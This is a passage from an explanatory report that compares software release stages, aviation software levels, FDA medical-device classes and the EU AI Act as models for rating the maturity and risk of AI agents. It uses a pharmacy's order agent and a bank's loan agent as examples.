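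The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C as one way to comply with the regulations but does not require it. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a manufacturer that chooses DO-178C must follow it in all applicable respects. In practice, the standard is hard to avoid. Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit* describes the previous edition as the primary route to approval for about two decades.

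### Maturity and consequence

Release stages describe how mature software is, while DO-178C levels are based on the consequences of its failure. The last column of the table below is a synthesis for agents.

| | Release stages | DO-178C levels | An agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What determines the rating | Completeness, testing and use | The worst result of a failure | Both |
| When the team can know it | As results come in | Before development | The risk tier before development, the stage as results come in |
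| Effect of a clean record | Promotion | None | More freedom, mainly for actions that staff can undo |
| Who bears the risk | Mostly people who chose that version | Everyone on board | Customers and people who never chose the agent |

Neither scheme can replace the other. A stable Kubernetes feature can still delete data if someone misuses it, and its stage doesn't indicate how bad that would be. A flight-control program is at Level A from the first day of development, when it may not work at all. Classifying an agent by both stage and risk tier shows how mature it is and how much harm it could cause.

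Under the aviation approach, a good safety record also doesn't lower the standard. Software that could bring down an aircraft stays at Level A even after ten years without an accident, unless engineers change the system so that a software failure would do less harm. Likewise, the pharmacy's rating for insulin cancellations could fall only if a wrong cancellation would do less harm, for instance because a second system always kept an emergency supply for the patient.

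### Behaviour that varies

Before a Kubernetes feature reaches general availability, its tests have to run for at least two weeks without "flakes", which are random failures with no change in the code. In ordinary software, a flaky test usually points to a fault that somebody can find and fix. An agent may fail at random with nothing to repair, so its release gate has to set a maximum failure rate instead of banning flakes.

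Fedora handled its intermittent crash by counting reports, which works when the people affected notice the failure and know where to report it. Users notice a crashed installation at once, but a patient whose order the agent has wrongly cancelled may not notice for days and may then blame the courier, so the pharmacy has to look for failures itself.

It is also hard to say when an agent is complete. Kubernetes developers can list what a feature does, and anything they add to it later gets its own switch and goes through the stages separately. This rule suits an agent's tools well. The pharmacy could add a tool for changing delivery addresses, switched off by default, without putting the agent's other work back into beta. It would still have to test the new tool together with the old ones, because an attacker could change the address and then have the agent send a prescription there.

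The detailed aviation objectives apply less well to AI agents. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) describes objectives that run from requirements through design and coding to verification, with each stage traceable to the others. Nobody can trace a language model's decision to cancel an order to a particular line of code, but developers can trace the refund tool's $200 limit or the rule that sends insulin cancellations to a pharmacist. The most rigorous engineering should go into these controls.

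### A model that somebody else changes

Before a release, Fedora freezes its main software repository and lets in only approved fixes, so testers know what they are testing. A company that rents its AI model may be unable to freeze its agent this way, because the supplier can change or retire the model.

Software projects have a milder form of this problem. The Kubernetes project promises not to replace a feature with a less stable one, but this rule can't apply when the replacement comes from outside the project. In that case, it promises only to try to provide a suitable path. The pharmacy can't promise its customers a stable agent if its supplier hasn't promised it a stable model. It should use a fixed model version where the supplier offers one, and ask how much notice it will get before that version is withdrawn, because a month may be too short to repeat thousands of tests.

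### Harm that outlasts the faulty version

Kubernetes requires that users can upgrade and then return to the previous release without converting their data, unless they have used features that exist only in the new one. By contrast, once Fedora's final meeting approves a version, the project cannot reverse the copying of that version to download sites worldwide, even if someone finds another bug.

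Fedora can ship a release with some known bugs because it can usually fix them afterwards. The Fedora Project's *Fedora Release Criteria* puts the schedule ahead of quality and notes that updates can fix bugs. A known security bug rated important or higher blocks the final release only if an update can't satisfactorily resolve it, for instance because the bug affects the installation itself.

An update can change an agent's future behavior but can't undo harm the agent has already caused, so the pharmacy can use Fedora's test if it asks whether the harm, rather than the software, can be repaired later. Clumsily drafted messages needn't delay the launch, because a later version can correct the problem. A fault that discloses a patient's diagnosis should block the launch even if the developers could fix the code in an hour.

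### A beta label and people outside the trial

A beta label is useful to someone who can decide whether and how to use the product. A customer who tries a Google Cloud Preview can keep it away from important systems, and a Fedora tester can install the beta on a spare laptop. Both accept some risk in return for early access.

An agent in beta can affect people who never agreed to test it. Suppose a customer agrees to test a pharmacy's agent and asks it to arrange a delivery for her father. If the agent sends his prescription to the wrong address, he is the one harmed, and he may never have heard of the trial. The agent's mistakes could also affect a doctor who receives a false message from it, or the next patient in line for the last box of insulin.

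Aircraft passengers are in a similar position, since they can't inspect the software or choose a safer version during the flight. The pharmacy should therefore base its beta controls on the harm the agent could do to anyone it can affect. The customer's consent might justify showing her clumsy drafts, but a person should still check the father's address before the agent sends his medicine.

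## Comparison with medical-device classes, and the law on regulated use

The pharmacy can choose its own beta controls as long as its agent handles only orders and refunds. Suppose the developers now want it to answer customers who ask how much insulin to take. Software that recommends doses to patients is generally a medical device, and in the United States a company can't launch one on the approval of its own reviewers alone.

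### Three classes and the routes to market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has sorted about 1,700 types of device into three classes, according to its *Classify Your Medical Device*. A device's class depends on how much control is needed to provide reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. The risks and controls below come from the FDA's *Regulatory Controls*.

| Class | Risk | Controls | Usual route to market |
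|---|---|---|---|
| I | Low to moderate | General controls | Most types need no submission |
| II | Moderate to high | General and special controls | 510(k) notification |
| III | High | General controls and premarket approval | Premarket approval |

General controls apply to every device unless a regulation exempts it. They require the maker to register with the FDA, follow good manufacturing practice and report injuries, and they allow the FDA to order a recall. A manual toothbrush is a device, though the FDA exempts it from some of these controls. Special controls are usually specific to one type of device, and include performance standards, patient registries and label warnings.

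In a 510(k) notification, a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology can differ if the differences raise no new kinds of safety questions and the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

The FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* calls premarket approval the most stringent type of submission, because the company needs valid scientific evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

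A new type of device has no predicate, so the law automatically puts it in class III. If general or special controls would be enough, the company can make a De Novo request to move it to class I or II. According to FDA slides, later products can then use the new device as their predicate.

An organisation could treat its agents similarly. The first agent of its kind would go in the top tier until somebody knew enough about its failures to write suitable controls. Later agents could start in a lower tier if they were similar enough to the first for those controls to suit them.

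### Why the classes are not stages

A single medical device doesn't move up a class as it matures, so classes I, II and III don't correspond to prototype, beta and production, even though both schemes have three steps that get stricter. A pacemaker is in class III before anyone has built it and is still there after a million operations, while a toothbrush stays in class I. The FDA does sometimes reclassify a whole type of device as evidence accumulates.

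A medical device's class depends on its intended use and the risk of that use. A program that calculates insulin doses isn't a medical device when it's used in a pharmacology course, but it becomes one when its maker offers it to patients.

An investigational study is a much closer match to a beta. It lets a company try an unapproved device on people to collect evidence. If the device poses a significant risk, the company needs approval from both the FDA and an institutional review board, a committee that protects research participants. If it doesn't, the board's approval is enough, although rules on consent and monitoring still apply. A study in which software chose patients' insulin doses would very likely count as significant-risk.

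US device law already works much like the two-way scheme for agents. A study of an investigational device corresponds to a deployment stage, and how strict its controls are depends on the possible harm. A software company can offer a beta to anyone who clicks a button, but the maker of an investigational device can't promote it as safe or sell it for profit.

The FDA is also piloting a looser arrangement, called TEMPO, for digital devices that help people with chronic diseases. Participating companies can ask the FDA not to enforce some requirements, including premarket authorisation and the rules for investigational devices, while they collect data from real use. In July 2026, the FDA chose the first participant, a program from the glucose-monitor maker Dexcom that gives patients data and guidance on their metabolism (FDA, 2026). The agency plans to admit up to about ten companies in each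 of four areas of care. This arrangement resembles a waiver with a temporary safeguard, except that the regulator, not the company, grants it.

### Where dose advice would fall

An agent can be dangerous without needing any regulator's permission to launch. The pharmacy's current agent, for example, is in the high tier but probably isn't a medical device, because US law excludes software that only provides administrative support to a healthcare facility.

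Giving dose advice would change the agent's legal position. In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a matrix that places software in one of four categories, from I to IV (the highest). The category depends on the seriousness of the patient's condition and the significance of the software's information.

| Patient's condition | Informs care | Drives care | Treats or diagnoses |
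|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Non-serious | I | I | II |

The agent only informs care when it explains what "take with food" means on a label. It drives care when it drafts a dose for a pharmacist to consider, and it treats a patient when it tells him to inject 14 units of insulin tonight. Type 2 diabetes is arguably a serious condition for most patients and a critical one for a patient whose blood sugar is already dangerously low. A single sentence giving a patient a dose could therefore move the agent from category I or II to category III or IV.

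IEC 62304, an international standard for developing medical software, rates the software by the harm its failure could contribute to.

| Safety class | Worst harm | Main engineering work |
|---|---|---|
| A | No injury | Written requirements and tests of the whole system |
| B | Non-serious injury | The above, plus a documented architecture and tests of the parts |
| C | Death or serious injury | The above, plus a detailed design for each part |

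The medical-device classes closely resemble the levels for aircraft software. Developers must assume that the software will fail, so they can't justify a lower class by arguing that failure is unlikely. This is sensible for a new agent, because nobody knows its failure rate. An insulin calculator would be class C unless something outside the software reduced the harm.

Outside protection can include hardware, a separate program or a medical procedure, so a pharmacy where a pharmacist checks every dose might argue for a lower class. This is risky, because reviewers miss errors and the pharmacy might later drop the check to save time. If the pharmacy does use the check to justify a lower class, dropping the check should automatically restore the higher one.

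The standard also lets developers give separate parts of a system different classes if they can show that a failure in one part won't spread to another. Agent developers can use this rule to confine the hardest engineering to parts outside the language model, and one company appears to have built its product this way.

### An insulin agent with FDA clearance

On 23 December 2025, after an 85-day review, the FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc, software that gives insulin instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. The company, also called UpDoc, announced the clearance in June 2026 and described the product as the first medical-device software with language models that talk to patients (McGuireWoods, *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, 2026).

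A clinician first sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood-sugar targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports blood-sugar readings, meals and symptoms by typing or talking to the UpDoc Agent. Separate software calculates the next dose from the clinician's settings. If the patient mentions a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

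The language model can therefore hold a conversation but doesn't choose the dose. This is close to the principle in *Never the Number*, though a model that records the wrong reading could still cause a wrong dose. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* requires later versions to keep the dosing logic deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same dose.

MedTech Dive reported after August 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, which seems to contradict the company behind UpDoc. The disagreement may be about what the FDA reviewed. The agency's decision summary describes a "Conversation Service" and never mentions a language model, and its clearance letter treats UpDoc as a drug dose calculator.

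UpDoc is in class II, even though a wrong insulin dose can kill. It had a predicate, an older insulin calculator called d-Nav, and the FDA considers the controls for that type of device sufficient. The three classes therefore rank danger imperfectly, and an organisation shouldn't copy them directly as risk tiers.

If the pharmacy wanted to offer dose advice, it could try a similar design and use UpDoc or d-Nav as its predicate. A prescriber would need to set each patient's plan. An agent that worked out doses from its own general knowledge would be a very different product, so neither predicate would help much.

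### Changes approved in advance

A company normally needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in its intended use. This rule suits a metal implant better than software that its maker updates every month.

A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review future changes with the original device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lists three parts of a plan: the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. The company can make those changes without another submission if it follows the plan. Companies can use a plan for devices on the 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval routes.

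UpDoc's clearance includes such a plan. The FDA's decision summary mentions six categories of change but lists only five.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Default values and definitions | Raising or lowering the maximum dose a clinician can set |
| Insulin products | Adding a newly approved insulin |
| Dosing features | Adjusting a dose for the carbohydrate in a meal |
| Interface | Adding Spanish or Mandarin |
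| Data input | Importing readings from another glucose monitor |

Each change must pass every automated test. Imported readings must exactly match readings entered by hand, with no unit conversion errors. Clinical experts review the changes, and the company must tell users about them.

Some of these changes seem large. Adjusting doses for meals adds a new way of calculating doses, and raising the maximum loosens one of the main safeguards. The plan forbids changes to the "core clinical decision-making", but it isn't obvious what that includes. The FDA presumably saw more detail than it published.

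None of the listed categories covers replacing the language model, which is the change most agent developers would want to make. However, a 100% pass rate would be hard to apply to that change because a model's answers vary.

A plan for agents should set a maximum failure rate instead. The pharmacy could write such a plan for its order agent, even though no regulator requires one.

| Proposed change | Approved in advance? | Condition |
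|---|---|---|
| New version of the same model | Yes | All attack tests, plus 3,000 new and varied conversations without a disclosure |
| Messages in Polish | Yes | The same tests in Polish, with a Polish-speaking pharmacist checking a sample |
| Refund limit of $500 | No | New risk rating and approval |
| Dose advice | No | Authorisation from the regulator |

The 3,000 conversations put an upper bound of about 0.1% on the disclosure rate. The plan also needs to specify what happens if a new version fails. Normally, the old version should be kept.

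Such a plan is compatible with the rule that a change voids an earlier approval, because the new version still has to pass a test that reviewers agreed on in advance. The plan mainly saves time, since nobody has to hold a meeting or argue about the threshold after seeing the results.

The plan fails if a supplier changes the model without telling anyone. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an article by the consultancy Innolitics, suggests rerunning a performance test every night to detect such changes. A nightly test is useful, but patients may have used the changed model for most of a day before the test detects the change.

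### What the FDA is considering for generative AI

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, changes no rules. *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice.

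The paper rates each function on two scales. The first measures what the software does, which can be giving neutral information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, or acting by itself. The second measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Advice on adjusting insulin gets a high rating even though it is only information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection gets a lower rating than autonomously starting treatment for a stroke.

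Innolitics explains that the FDA would judge directiveness by substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to a recommended dose wouldn't lower its directiveness rating. The FDA would also consider where realistic conversations lead. At the pharmacy, for example, a customer could ask about a delivery, mention a high reading and then ask what to do about it. The agent might then start giving medical advice without anyone having decided that it should.

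The scales resemble Safin and Balta's separation of autonomy from agency, and the matrix of worst effect and likelihood. The scales don't yet determine any controls. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), it is unclear how they would map onto classes I, II and III, or how much evidence each combination would require.

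For agents, the proposed tests cover whether the software plans within its limits, recognises errors in its tools and stops for a person before an irreversible action. The FDA also asks whether agents need further oversight and how device makers should detect changes to another company's model. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) also highlights the question of detecting changes. One idea is for a model's developer to give the FDA a confidential file that describes the model's training data and known failures and commits the developer to giving notice of updates. The device maker could refer to the file but would still have to test its own product.

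The most contentious idea is to accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells help with FDA submissions, strongly supports this because a pre-launch study tests one frozen version and costs money the company hasn't yet earned. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the FDA already allows a similar exchange in some cases but has been reluctant to use it.

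Whether monitoring after launch can replace evidence required before launch depends on whether the agent's mistakes can be reversed. Monitoring works well for an agent that summarises notes, because a clinician can correct a bad summary and the developers can learn from it. If an agent recommends too much insulin, monitoring may show what went wrong only after a patient is in hospital. For that kind of action, monitoring should be in addition to the evidence required before launch.

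### Whether the classes work

Critics of the 510(k) route object that it can accept resemblance to an older device in place of evidence about the new one. *Medical Devices and the Public's Health*, a 2011 report by a committee of the US Institute of Medicine, concluded that a finding of equivalence generally doesn't establish that a device is safe and effective. It recommended replacing the route, but the FDA kept it.

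Small differences can also compound. Suppose each new device fails 5% more often than its predicate, a difference too small for the tests to detect. After ten generations, the failure rate would be $1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$ times the original, even though every comparison looked acceptable.

Both sides can cite UpDoc. The FDA's decision summary has "Not applicable" under clinical studies, and the product falls under a regulation originally meant for lung-function calculators. The counterargument is that UpDoc's arithmetic resembles d-Nav's and follows a clinician's plan, so a new trial of the arithmetic might add little. The company also submitted software tests and studies in which patients and clinicians used the product.

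This reply is fairly convincing about the calculator but much less so about the conversation, which is the new part. If a patient says "one eighty" and the agent records 80, the calculator will give the wrong dose even though it is working correctly. The user studies may have covered such errors, but the summary doesn't give a rate for them.

Studies of recalls offer some evidence, but they are hard to interpret. *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 of devices that the FDA considered capable of causing serious harm or death. Of these devices, 80 (71%) had come through the 510(k) route and 21 (19%) through premarket approval.

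These recall counts don't show that the 510(k) route is less safe, because the FDA clears thousands of devices that way each year and gives full premarket approval to only a few dozen new ones. The rate of serious recalls per device could easily have been higher after premarket approval. Even a higher rate wouldn't show that premarket approval works badly, since it covers the most dangerous devices.

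*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) covers 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, or about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Most of the recalls involved devices without reported clinical validation.

The early recalls are worrying, but their timing partly reflects when the study took place. Many of the 950 devices were recent, and one authorised in early 2024 couldn't yet have had a recall in its second year. A recall can range from a software fix to the removal of a dangerous product. Nearly all AI devices have come through the 510(k) route, so the study can't show whether a stricter route would have prevented the recalls.

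A proper test of the classes would compare similar devices that took different routes, and neither study does this. Organisations that assign tiers to agents could improve on these studies with little effort by recording each agent's tier, controls at launch, number of tasks and incidents. They could then at least compare incident rates instead of totals.

### High-risk AI in the European Union

The EU's AI Act also regulates by use, but covers far more than medicine. It bans some practices outright and imposes duties on "high-risk" systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes two ways in which a system can become high-risk:

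- **A listed use:** the system works in a field such as biometrics, employment, education, migration or access to essential services, for a purpose that the Act lists.
- **A regulated product:** the system is part of a product covered by EU safety law, or is such a product itself, and the product needs an outside assessment.

A system with a listed use can be exempt from the label if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, doesn't materially influence the decision, and doesn't profile people. An agent that sorts loan documents into folders might qualify, but one that scores the applicants wouldn't.

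Before a high-risk system enters the market, its provider (usually the company that developed it) must:

- manage its risks throughout its life
- check that its training and test data are suitable
- write technical documentation and instructions
- build in automatic logs and human oversight
- show that it is accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose
- complete a conformity assessment, which checks all this against the Act, and in most cases register the system in an EU database.

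Many of these duties resemble the controls in the production and regulated-use columns of the deployment categories table. But the Act requires nothing equivalent to a tested rollback for the agent's actions, so a provider could comply and still have no way to reverse a wrong decision.

Human oversight means that people can understand the system's limits, notice problems, override its output and stop it. They must also stay aware of their tendency to trust the machine. The Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors they must catch. A bank whose reviewers approve everything within two seconds would probably struggle to defend its oversight, but it would have to discover the problem through its own tests.

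The Act allows a form of beta testing, in which a provider can test many high-risk systems in real conditions before completing the conformity assessment, usually for up to six months. The provider needs a plan approved by the authorities and, in most cases, the informed consent of the people involved. The Act also requires that the system's decisions can be reversed or disregarded.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

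Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties. It came into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The EU wanted the necessary technical standards to be ready first, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Two new bans, one of them on "nudifier" apps | None | 2 December 2026 |
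| Duties for listed high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The new bans already apply, but most of the duties for high-risk systems don't yet. A private company's system that is on the market before its deadline is exempt from these duties until its design changes significantly. That exemption may not last long for an agent whose developers keep giving it new models and tools.

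### A bank's loan agent

Euronews (2025) mentioned assessing loan applications as a high-risk use when the European Commission proposed the delay. Suppose a bank in the EU builds an agent that reads applications, retrieves credit records and refuses the weakest applicants.

From 2 December 2027, the bank will have to complete a conformity assessment before launching such an agent. For credit scoring, the bank can carry out the assessment itself. It must also assess the agent's effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it. An agent that only detects financial fraud isn't on the list, so these duties probably wouldn't apply to Huang's fraud-detection example.

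EU data protection law already restricts decisions made entirely by software if they seriously affect someone, and gives refusing an online credit application as an example. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but the applicant must normally be able to get a person to review the decision. The bank's agent would probably be unlawful today if it refused people with no route to a human reviewer.

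Calling the agent a pilot wouldn't help. A safer first version would give a loan officer a summary with no score or recommendation. Safin and Balta note that the law limits both what an agent can access and which decisions it can make, so the bank would still have to justify each record the agent reads.

### Legal bars and a company's own rules

An organisation's launch record should show whether each blocking control comes from the law or from its own policy, because different people can lift the two kinds of block.

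| Reason not to launch | Source | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| The pharmacy's agent gives insulin doses without FDA authorisation | Law | The FDA |
| The bank's loan agent has no conformity assessment in January 2028 | Law | Nobody at the bank |
| The same agent has none in January 2027 | The bank's policy, if it adopts the duties early | The bank's risk owner |
| Nobody has tested the off switch on the pharmacy's order agent | The pharmacy's policy | The chief pharmacist |

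The bank would be sensible to adopt the EU's duties early, because adding logs and oversight to a finished agent is harder than designing them in. But it should record this as its own decision, not as a legal requirement. If staff believe that every internal rule is required by law, they may stop taking legal requirements seriously once they see a manager waive one of those rules.

Legal permission doesn't prove that an agent is ready. In its letter to UpDoc, the FDA warns that clearance doesn't mean the device complies with other federal laws. Clearance also doesn't show that a particular clinic has someone available when the system locks and tells a patient to seek help. The pharmacy's order agent needs no clearance, yet it failed the pharmacy's off-switch test.

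For now, the pharmacy should have its agent pass questions about doses to a pharmacist instead of answering them. A separate filter should hold back any message that mentions a number of units, because an instruction in the prompt won't be enough. The launch tests should include long conversations that begin with a late delivery and end with a frightened customer asking how much to inject.
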